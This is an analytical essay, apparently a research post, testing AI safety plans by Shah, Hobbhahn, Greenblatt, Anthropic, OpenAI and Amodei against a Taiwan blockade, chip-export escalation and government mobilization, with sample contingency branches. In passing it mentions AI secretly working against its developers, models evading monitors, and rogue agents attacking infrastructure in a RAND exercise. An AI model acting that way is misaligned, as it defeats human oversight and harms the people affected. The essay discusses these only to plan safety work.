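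Shah and colleagues also argue that compute can plausibly keep growing at its recent rate until 2030. They rely on a 2024 study of four possible technical limits: electricity, chip production, training data and the speed at which data can pass through a model during training. The study found that a 2030 training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, with about 100 million H100-equivalents available for it. In the earlier example of a cutoff starting in 2027, the whole world would have only 89 million after two years.

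They do consider what would happen if AI progress slowed drastically. Much of their research would then matter less, but they think the plan would "fail relatively gracefully," because the danger would also shrink. This is convincing if the slowdown comes from a technical limit, since that would hold everyone back. After a chip cutoff, however, algorithms would keep improving and a government could pool the remaining chips, so slower progress might not mean less danger.

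Shah and colleagues don't know how soon powerful AI will arrive, so they favor safety methods that a developer can quickly add to its existing training process. This would help in a crisis, because a team with a few weeks' warning could apply those methods sooner than it could finish a theoretical breakthrough. But Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually do most of the thinking in safety research, and those systems would need chips.

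### Hobbhahn's plan for very short timelines

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) is more explicit about politics. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, considers what an AI company should do if it expects to have AI that can replace a top researcher by 2027 and won't accept more than a three-month delay. He thinks the company must, at a minimum, protect its model weights well enough to stop ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and make sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially isn't secretly working against its developers and getting away with it.

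He imagines one AI project, or a few, almost certainly in the United States and protected by the American government and military. The project keeps its best model from the public and uses it mostly for safety work, perhaps doing a century's worth of human research in less than a year.

Hobbhahn also assumes or hopes that no war derails the project, for example by forcing it to spend most of its resources on making AI more capable instead of safer. He assumes or hopes, too, that other governments don't sabotage the training runs, that company leaders can be trusted, and that international governance of AI is good enough. He assumes no major treaties and no large new laws in the United States or Britain. The project could still have military protection under these assumptions, because the US government could provide guards and security staff under a contract. But a government that guarded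 the project would probably also want a say in what it did.

One commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* observed that the plan also assumes governments won't react in time, which leaves most of the work to companies and the researchers who can influence them. The commenter thought this plausible but far from certain, since the US government has acted suddenly on national security before, as with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. The commenter suggested a separate plan that works mainly through government, and Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see one.

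A chip shortage would make the technical side of the plan harder to carry out. Hobbhahn wants models to keep reasoning in words that people can read so that monitors can catch bad intentions, and he would accept twice the cost for this in normal uses and up to five times when the stakes are high. A year into the cutoff described earlier, the world would have about half the compute it had expected. A company with half its expected chips and double the cost per task could do only a quarter of the work it had planned. Hobbhahn suspects that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse the extra cost even in peacetime.

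### Greenblatt's plans and the lead they need

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work safely out of AI that might be misaligned. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts his plans by how much political will there is:

- Plan A: governments cooperate closely and take about 10 years over a slow, controlled transition to advanced AI.
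- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years for concentrated safety work.
- Plan C: the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on alignment, then quickly hands further work to AI systems, even if the arrangement is "janky."
- Plan D: a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

He also has a Plan E for a world with even less will than that.

Of the six discussed here, these plans come closest to offering different branches for different circumstances, but the choice among them depends on how seriously people take the danger, not on particular events. A blockade would probably rule out Plan A for as long as it lasted. It could also make Plan C easier, because a lead over other American companies would last longer.

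Suppose the leading company's nearest rival would have to double its effective compute to reach the leader's present position. At the growth rates in the overhang example, this normally takes six months. With no new chips, it would take about 17 months through better algorithms alone. The leader would also progress more slowly, but it could spend several more months on safety before anyone overtook it. It would lose this advantage if the rival bought chips from failing companies, a spy stole the leader's weights, or the government made the two companies share.

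### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on what their competitors do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, Anthropic wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports about its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades itself against these goals, but they aren't firm commitments.

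In a war, Anthropic might not know whether it had a lead over its rivals. Today it can judge a rival by trying the rival's public models. If governments kept the strongest models secret, Anthropic would have to guess, and it would have a commercial reason to conclude that its competitors were close behind. It could more easily continue its Risk Reports, because it already removes sensitive material from them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of the August 2026 report.

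OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A military project might never release its model, in which case the clause wouldn't apply even if the project put heavy pressure on OpenAI. If officials told OpenAI about such a project in secret, the company might be unable to explain publicly why it wanted weaker safeguards.

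Neither policy would protect a company from a government order. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a valid federal order would override state law. OpenAI could tell officials that a model had reached the "Critical" level in its framework and needed more protection before development continued. The officials might agree, but the framework could not make them wait.

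### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei's plan depends more directly on relations between states than any of the others. In his September essay, he argued that AI had begun to advance much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and thought a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to slow down, but not stop, for long enough to make each model safe.

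His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check what the company is really doing.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act effectively on their own, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models. If he is right, extra time during a chip shortage would be more useful now than a few years ago. A one-year chip cutoff would set AI back about nine months if progress followed compute exactly. But a shortage would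 not provide the evaluators and shared standards that an agreement could.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own in September. The second step is harder because some of the agreements would raise legal problems and require government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes this support as an antitrust waiver. Amodei expects laws to take time and wants companies to start by setting voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump at first called the push to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But two weeks later he and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Amodei says favored measures similar to his first step.

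The third step creates the largest conflict within the plan. Amodei wants China to cooperate, but he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible," according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Tighter export controls, which are a shock to most plans, are therefore part of this one. Washington granted the data center request two months later, with its November rule on renting chips.

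Beijing responded quickly and angrily. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook." Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the objection more usefully, asking KNBA what safety cooperation would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute.

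Rivals can agree on limits while one of them withholds technology from the other. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the negotiations that produced the first SALT agreement on nuclear missiles in 1972. But by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a limit didn't leave it permanently behind. China has about a seventh of the compute that the United States has, so Beijing might see a limit on AI progress as a way to preserve that gap.

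According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, modeled on SALT. The writer objects that satellites could count missiles but can't show whether an AI in a data center is training its successor or answering routine questions. This objection is much weaker against the bioweapons ban, which would be worth having even if neither side could fully verify the other's compliance.

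The same article criticizes Amodei's reliance on chip controls, using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. The model's results depend on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. The writer thinks Amodei is planning for the last case. In the model, the trailing player stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and reducing its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

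The model covers only four factors and real governments weigh more, so it can't settle whether chip controls work. It does suggest why the third step would be fragile in a war over Taiwan. The American lead in compute would probably shrink, and both governments would probably think that winning the AI race mattered more than it had before the war. In the model, a large advantage for the winner is the strongest factor making an agreement irrational.

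In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) still wants Washington to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." He now proposes American legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

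His plan also leaves the American lead open to Chinese retaliation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centers use many Chinese components, so new chip controls could provoke a response that slows data center construction.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future and is not itself a recommendation. But people test their plans against scenarios, so it matters which wars a scenario includes.

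In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China's leaders consider acting against Taiwan because they are losing the competition for compute. In one of the scenario's two endings, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of trailing American companies and transfer most of their computing power to the leading one, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A plan tested against *AI 2027* would therefore have to account for a government merger of AI projects, but not for a war that started for reasons unrelated to AI.

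*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions a later scenario that has the same limitation, because both governments already see AI as decisive by the time of its 2034 blockade. In an earlier war over Taiwan's status, officials might give AI developers' chips to other users or trade away access to TSMC without understanding what they were giving up.

Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It describes compute as the most important ingredient in building advanced models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. It sees the main task as not making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. This assumes that Washington's own policy determines whether the lead lasts. But much of the lead depends on factories in Taiwan, and Beijing could interrupt their production whatever Washington's export policy was.

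The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also forecasts when advanced AI will arrive. Its 2026 forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude wars, chip shortages and government-ordered delays.

The difference matters when someone uses one of these dates for planning. Suppose a forecast of this kind gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years. If the risk of a blockade or invasion of Taiwan is 5% a year, the chance of avoiding both for five years is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Even if every such conflict delayed transformative AI beyond the five years, the chance of it arriving in time would be at least 0.5 × 0.77, or 39%. The chance would be closer to 50% if some conflicts began after transformative AI arrived or delayed it only briefly. This adjustment is smaller than most disagreements among forecasters, but someone who read the 50%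 as a prediction about the real world would be too confident.

### What companies tell their investors

American securities rules require public companies to disclose the main risks to shareholders, and chip companies discuss Taiwan openly in these disclosures. TSMC warns in its annual reports that tension between China and Taiwan could hurt its business and share price. Nvidia and AMD tell investors that such tension could disrupt production of their chips. Microsoft, which rents computing power to AI developers, says its data centers depend on a supply of AI processors.

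These statements show that the industry knows about the problem, but not that managers expect a war. Lawyers include almost any serious danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue a company that knew about a danger and failed to mention it. The filings usually give no probabilities and little detail about what the company would do. Nvidia's annual report discloses that a conflict might stop the supply of accelerators, but OpenAI's safety framework contains no instructions for testing models if that happened.

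As private companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have not had to make such disclosures. In September, The New Indian Express described Anthropic as preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion. A prospectus would have to describe the main risks to the business, which should include Taiwan because Anthropic uses so many accelerators. The prospectus might explain this dependence more fully than Anthropic's safety staff have in public.

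### Where each plan would fail first

The table applies three shocks to the six plans. The blockade lasts a year and leaves the world with about half the expected compute. In the control escalation, the United States suddenly bans selling or renting chips to China, and China retaliates. In the mobilization, Washington tells AI companies whose work to do first and which information to keep secret. The last three columns are judgments based on what each plan depends on, not predictions by its author.

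| Plan | Main assumption | Closest thing to a branch | First to fail in a blockade | First to fail in a control escalation | First to fail in a mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Compute and research effort grow gradually | An argument that the plan fails safely if progress stalls | Safety research done by AI systems | Little at first | Step-by-step testing of larger models |
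| Hobbhahn | No war, sabotage or major new laws | None, though he names war as a threat | Readable reasoning, because of its cost | Protection from theft and sabotage | Use of the best model for safety research |
| Greenblatt | Political will determines the time available | A separate plan for each level of will | Plan A's international cooperation | Plan A's international cooperation | The company's control of its lead in Plan C |
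| Anthropic's policy | The company can tell whether it leads | It would pause only with a significant lead | Compute for the roadmap's alignment goals | Little at first | Its knowledge of competitors |
| OpenAI's framework | Rivals' dangerous systems are public | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system | Time and chips for thorough testing | Little at first | The company's control of deployment |
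| Amodei | The US can lead while China cooperates | Four levels of agreement with China | Talks with China | Talks with China | Access for outside evaluators |

Mobilization is the hardest case for Hobbhahn's plan because it would fulfill some of his assumptions but could still defeat the plan's main purpose. The government would protect the project, as he hopes, and probably better than the company could. That could achieve his first minimum goal, securing the model's weights. But he wants the project's best model to work mainly on safety, and a government at war would have other uses for it.

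Which of Greenblatt's plans applies depends on what officials want. A government that took the danger seriously could use its wartime powers to give developers the one to three years in Plan B. If it only wanted to win, safety staff would be left with something like Plan D, in a project that was harder to leave or criticize. Either government might describe its actions in the same words, so staff would learn more about its aims from the share of chips they received.

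Amodei's plan is hardest to judge after chip controls tighten, because he wants controls and talks at the same time. The Shenzhen meeting is mildly encouraging, since it went ahead despite the new rule on renting chips. But that rule would set China back by only a few months. A ban that threatened to leave China years behind, or one issued during a blockade, would be a much harder test.

American developers would notice an escalation in chip controls less than the other two shocks, at least for a few months. Their chips would keep arriving, and some developers might get the chips that Chinese customers could no longer buy. If China stopped selling minerals or data-center parts in retaliation, the effects would reach American developers later and look more like a partial chip shortage.

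### When a plan can reasonably leave politics out

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls it "perfectly reasonable" to build a forecast without outside shocks, as long as forecasters clearly say they left them out and, ideally, estimate how likely they are. Safety plans can leave out shocks on the same terms. An engineer designing a monitor for AI agents can't prevent a blockade and would learn little by writing about one. Karnofsky held politics fixed in his nearcast for a similar reason.

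Hobbhahn does well by this standard. His list makes clear that the plan assumes there is no war, although he doesn't estimate the chance of one. Shah and colleagues also state their assumption about inputs and say they would have to reconsider their approach if AI development changed fundamentally. The two company policies do worse because they commit a company to testing and safeguards but don't cover what happens if it loses the chips or the freedom to carry them out.

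A safety plan that leaves out an invasion of Taiwan is easier to defend than one that leaves out export controls. A blockade or invasion probably won't happen during a three-year plan, but new chip controls or another round of Chinese retaliation almost certainly will.

Leaving out an event also does less harm when that event wouldn't change what anyone should do now. This is true of most of Google DeepMind's technical work, because its researchers would want better monitoring and more reliable training with or without a war. But the risk of a blockade should affect how much compute Anthropic sets aside for alignment, since it may be impossible to buy more once a blockade has begun. The risk of a crisis also matters for Amodei's third step, because diplomats who expected talks to stop in a crisis would try to settle the most useful agreements first.

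## How a safety plan could include branches for shocks

A branch is a set of instructions that planners write in advance for a specific event, with a trigger that shows everyone when to start following them. Armies have long prepared branches for wars they hoped to avoid. To write one for a blockade of Taiwan, an AI developer would first have to work out which parts of its safety plan a blockade would make unworkable.

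### Assumption-based planning

One method for doing this dates from the end of the Cold War. The US Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, and then the Soviet bloc collapsed. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American military, suggested that planners start from the plan they already have and ask what must stay true for it to work. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the method into five steps:

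1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that the plan depends on and that could fail while it is running.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable events that show an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the failure less likely.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway.

An assumption matters here only if planners would have to change the plan significantly on learning it was false. Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. When RAND's researchers went through the Army's draft doctrine with the people who wrote it, they agreed on 23 assumptions, but the draft stated only 15 of them. One of the other eight was that American long-range weapons would work. Similarly, a company that promises to test every model before release assumes it will have the chips to do so, even if its policy never mentions them.

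To find out what might change, RAND asked 16 experts, nearly half of them military officers, to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army should be doing in it. Their questions showed which changes they thought mattered. An AI company could run the same exercise in an afternoon, using three years instead of 30. It should invite people who buy chips or follow Chinese politics as well as its own researchers, because Dewar and colleagues found that outsiders may be better at this step.

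A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues give an example from the oil company Shell, which was deciding whether to build a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. Its planners worried that a friendlier Soviet Union might sell Europe cheap gas, so they listed reformers whose rise would show that this was coming, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, a move anyone could have read about in a newspaper.

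Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with a nervous planner who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbor's is a hedging action. For an AI developer, buying some chips from a supplier outside Taiwan would be a shaping action. Getting security clearances for outside evaluators would be a hedging action, because it wouldn't prevent a war but would make one less damaging to safety work.

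Planners can put off some actions. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption in the plan could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action would take. An action can wait if the warning would probably come early enough to complete it. A security clearance can take 18 months, as Anthropic found, and a quarantine of Taiwan could begin within days, so a developer that wants cleared evaluators in a crisis has to start the process now. It can wait until the crisis begins to decide whether to cancel its next training run.

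Seven kinds of shock can occur in 127 combinations (2^7 − 1), which would be hard to plan for one by one. Dewar and colleagues instead treat each failed assumption separately, which reduces the 127 cases to seven. They make an exception only where a combination clearly has special effects. They also cite experience from business planning that more than six imagined worlds become unwieldy.

An AI developer could reduce the number of branches by writing one for each condition its plan depends on, regardless of what causes that condition to fail. A blockade, an invasion and a major earthquake in Taiwan would all stop chips from arriving, and much of the response would be the same. Three branches would cover most cases: the loss of chips, a new trade restriction and government direction. A blockade combined with a mobilization probably deserves a separate branch, because a government that took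 control of AI companies during a shortage would also decide who got the chips.

### One plan for many futures

RAND later developed another method, robust decision making, which doesn't require planners to write a separate response to each event. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which credits Dewar's work as an inspiration, applies it to problems where people can't agree on how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or which outcomes are best. A computer generates hundreds to millions of possible futures, and analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

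The researchers tried this on sustainable development over the 21st century. After rejecting several simpler policies, they settled on one that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. They asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those too. They then described the few futures in which it would still do badly, so that decision makers would know the risks they were accepting.

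Analysts can compare plans by their regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan for a particular future. In this made-up example, an AI developer is deciding how much compute to reserve for safety work and gives each policy an overall score out of ten in each of three futures.

| Policy | No shock | Blockade | Mobilization | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
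| Reserve of 20% at all times | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Reserve of 10%, doubled in a crisis | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If the developer thinks there is a 90% chance of no shock and a 5% chance of each kind of shock, having no reserve gives the best average score, 9.2 against 8.65 for the adjustable reserve. An analyst looking for a robust plan would still choose the adjustable reserve, because it never scores more than one point below the best policy. The adjustable reserve also has the best average if the chance of a shock, split evenly between the two kinds, is between about 22% and 75%. Above that, the constant 20% reserve does better.

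The case for general flexibility rests on this kind of result. A company with spare cash, spare chips and sensible managers can respond to events nobody listed, whereas a company that plans a specific branch might prepare for the wrong war. But the best-performing policy in the table also contains a branch, because someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a crisis and what to do with the reserve. RAND's researchers found that robust plans are often adaptive in this way. Flexibility also doesn't help with anything that takes longer to arrange than the crisis allows, such as a security clearance.

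Robust decision making takes more resources than assumption-based planning. It needs a model that connects policies to outcomes, and nobody has a reliable one for an AI race during a war. A small safety team could carry out the five steps of assumption-based planning in a few weeks. It could then use the idea of regret from robust decision making to check whether its branches would do much harm if the future turned out differently.

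### When a branch is worth writing

A branch is worth writing if the probability of the shock, p, times the loss that the branch would avoid, L, is greater than the cost of preparing it, C:

p × L > C

Suppose preparing for a blockade takes 3 staff-months and would save 40 if a blockade came. The branch is then worth including if the chance of a blockade during the plan is higher than 7.5% (3 divided by 40). At the working estimate of 5% a year for a blockade or invasion, the chance is 5% over one year and 14% over three, so the branch is worth including in a plan that runs longer than about 18 months.

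The 40 months saved must be measured against improvising, because a competent team would manage something without a branch. The team should also allow for the chance that nobody follows the branch. If that chance is one half, the expected saving falls to 20 months, and the probability of a shock needed to justify the branch rises to 15%, slightly more than the risk over three years. Rehearsing the branch, or having the chief executive sign it, may therefore be worth more than adding detail.

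Counting only staff time also leaves out the worst possible loss: a company under pressure skips a safety test and releases a dangerous model. Nobody can reliably estimate that loss, but including it would make L larger. A branch justified by staff time alone is therefore a safe choice, and one that narrowly falls short may still be worthwhile.

Advanced AI may arrive before any shock, which would waste the preparation. This is a good objection for people who expect transformative AI within a year, because their chance of seeing a blockade first is only about 5%. Their time is also more valuable now. If a month of safety work this year is worth two months later, the probability needed in the example doubles to 15%. A shorter branch could still be worthwhile for them. If it took a quarter of a staff-month and saved 15 staff-months, it would be worth preparing at any probability above about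 3%, even with their time now counted double.

The objection is much weaker for trade restrictions. At least one is almost certain to occur during a three-year plan, so a branch is worth preparing even if its benefits only slightly outweigh the effort it takes.

A team that can't afford every branch has to set priorities. Dewar and colleagues measure risk by multiplying an assumption's importance by the probability that it fails, and they recommend starting with the responses that cost least relative to the risk. For an AI developer, that probably means writing down who decides what in a chip shortage before paying for anything expensive, such as a stockpile.

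### What AI crisis exercises have found

RAND has also run games about AI crises, called "Day After" exercises. According to Rich Girven, its researchers ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then learn how it has developed and discuss it again.

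*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players took the roles of National Security Council members advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading around the world.

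The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was the cause, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly work closely with China while mobilizing against it. Players therefore looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be infected.

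Players wanted a detailed response plan, a way to shut down particular systems, and a back channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI, all of which the government would have had to arrange in advance. Some also wanted a plan for continuing AI development during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI for defense. A safety team shouldn't assume that officials will want to slow AI down in a crisis.

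*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a game about an AGI race between the United States and China. The players learn that Beijing is spending $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if it made relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about AGI's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

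These games are better evidence of what people would ask for in a crisis than of what would help them. People who spend two hours handling an emergency without a plan will naturally say they want one. Nobody compared players who had a prepared plan with players who didn't, although Smith and colleagues suggest giving players draft plans to criticize in later sessions.

Players in the Robot Insurgency game were also told to assume that international politics would be much as it is today. The shock came from AI, not from a war or a loss of chips. Neither game covered what an AI company should do with its safety plan, but they suggest that a branch should start with actions that make sense before anyone knows exactly what has happened.

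### A sample branch for a blockade

The following example branch uses made-up numbers and is for an imaginary American developer that normally gives 10% of its compute to safety work.

The branch takes effect when any two of these things happen:

- Traffic at Taiwan's main ports stays below half its normal level for seven days.
- The developer's suppliers miss every delivery from Taiwan for two weeks.
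- The American or Taiwanese government publicly confirms that a blockade or quarantine has begun.

Even a large naval exercise would not trigger the branch by itself. The developer can wait for confirmation because it would still be installing chips that had left Taiwan earlier. To save time, it could have someone start counting its chips as soon as one of the three events happened.

| Subject | First week | First three months | First year |
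|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Guarantee safety work the amount it had before the crisis | Decide whether to start the next large training run, and give safety work a fifth of any chips this frees | Report safety's actual use of chips to the board every quarter |
| Outside evaluators | Check that those with clearances still have full access | Have them test every new model, including military versions | Have them tell the board whether testing has kept up |
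| Publications | Hold back only work that could help an attacker | Decide on each held paper within 30 days | Reconsider every withheld paper after six months |
| Foreign researchers | Tell them which contacts will continue | Keep exchanging published methods and warnings about accidents | Meet in a third country if both governments allow it |

The developer guarantees a fixed amount of compute because a fixed percentage would provide less if the total shrank. If the safety team had 10% of the compute and the government took half the developer's chips, 10% of the remainder would be half of what the team had before. Keeping the guaranteed amount would take 20% of the remainder. The branch also has to define safety work, or managers could meet the guarantee by relabeling other projects. Alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities would count, but ordinary filters on a customer's chatbot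 would not.

The chief executive could override the guarantee, because a rule with no exceptions would probably be abandoned in the first military emergency. The override would have to be in writing, with notice to the board, so that there is a record of who made it and why.

The developer has to get its outside evaluators cleared well before a crisis. Three would be a sensible minimum, in case one left and another fell ill. In the first week of the crisis, they would mostly confirm that their accounts still worked and that nobody had canceled a test to save chips. Later they would write a secret report for officials and a short public statement on whether the company had finished the tests it had promised.

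One safety researcher and one security specialist would review each sensitive paper. If they disagreed or missed the 30-day deadline, a named executive would have to decide, so that busy reviewers couldn't delay a paper indefinitely. The developer would send withheld safety findings to cleared staff at other American companies. It would also keep publishing harmless work at about its usual rate, because a rival can infer secret work from a sudden drop in publications, as the Soviet physicist Flyorov did in 1942.

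Contact with foreign researchers is the easiest item to lose, because ending it does no immediate harm. Before the crisis, the developer and a few foreign laboratories would each name two contacts and agree on a short list of topics. The list might include published alignment methods and signs that a model was evading control, but not model weights or unpublished abilities. Lawyers would check the list against export rules in the first week of the crisis. Foreign employees who couldn't work on classified projects would move to unclassified safety research instead of losing their jobs.

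Conditions for ending the branch are as important as its triggers, because emergency secrecy tends to last. The developer would return to normal once deliveries had stayed above 80% of their earlier level for three months. Every emergency rule would expire after a year unless the board renewed it by name. Within 60 days of returning to normal, the developer would publish whatever it had withheld or record a reason for not doing so.

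The guarantee for safety work would end last, because the most dangerous time could be when chip supply recovers. If supply caught up all at once, as in the overhang example, a company that usually tests its models every three months would have to test about every six weeks to keep growth between tests the same.

A rival could read a published branch as preparation for war. Dewar and colleagues illustrate the general problem with someone who meets a wild animal. Backing away gives the person a head start, but it may provoke an attack that standing firm might have discouraged. They suggest that planners may sometimes have to keep a hedging action secret or delay it until the shaping actions are clearly failing.

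How much this matters depends on what is in the branch. A promise to protect safety research during a chip shortage threatens nobody, but a government plan to pool every large data center on the first day of a blockade could convince Beijing that it had to strike early. The developer in the example could publish nearly everything, keeping evaluators' names and security arrangements private, and describe the public trigger as a large fall in chip deliveries from any cause. Keeping the whole branch secret would be a mistake, because outsiders couldn't hold the company to its promises.

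### Changes for export controls and mobilization

An escalation of export controls needs a lighter response, because an American developer would probably keep receiving chips. The branch would start when a government published a new rule, and the first step would be a legal check of how the rule affected foreign staff, overseas data centers and research contacts. The developer would wait 90 days before canceling any major project, since the American and Chinese governments might reach a deal. If it received chips that Chinese customers could no longer buy, safety work would get its usual 10% of them.

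A Chinese developer that lost access to American chips would need a plan much closer to the blockade branch. The developer might also need to start following it as soon as news of the rule leaked, before rivals bought the remaining capacity.

In a mobilization, this branch of the plan would start with the first government order changing whose work came first or who could see that work. The developer would ask for the order in writing, with an end date, and ask officials to sign for any safety test they wanted to skip. Evaluators with security clearances would matter most in this branch because they might be the only outsiders still able to see the model. The developer would give employees a list of officials to whom they could lawfully report a problem.

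Safety teams might have little say in a war, which would make a branch less useful. The government could override much of it, and a company that wanted military contracts might not resist. The comparison of preparation time with expected savings can account for this. If there were only a one-in-four chance that officials would respect it, the branch in the earlier example would save an expected 10 staff-months in a mobilization, so 3 months of preparation would be worthwhile only if the chance of mobilization exceeded 30%. A simpler branch that took half a month to prepare and had the same expected saving would be worthwhile if that chance exceeded 5%.

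Officials don't all want the same thing. The players in the Two Moonshots sessions reached different conclusions depending on how they judged the technology, and they wanted the government to be able to check a company's claims about it. Safety researchers could help with those checks, and they would have more influence if officials already knew them before an order was issued.

A safety team has the most say while the government still needs the company's agreement, so the developer could ask for its safety guarantee and its evaluators' access when it negotiates an ordinary defense contract, years before any mobilization. The Pentagon has refused to let companies limit lawful uses of their models, but a clause that protects testing doesn't ask for such limits. Commanders also have a reason to want testing, because they need to know whether a model will do what they expect.
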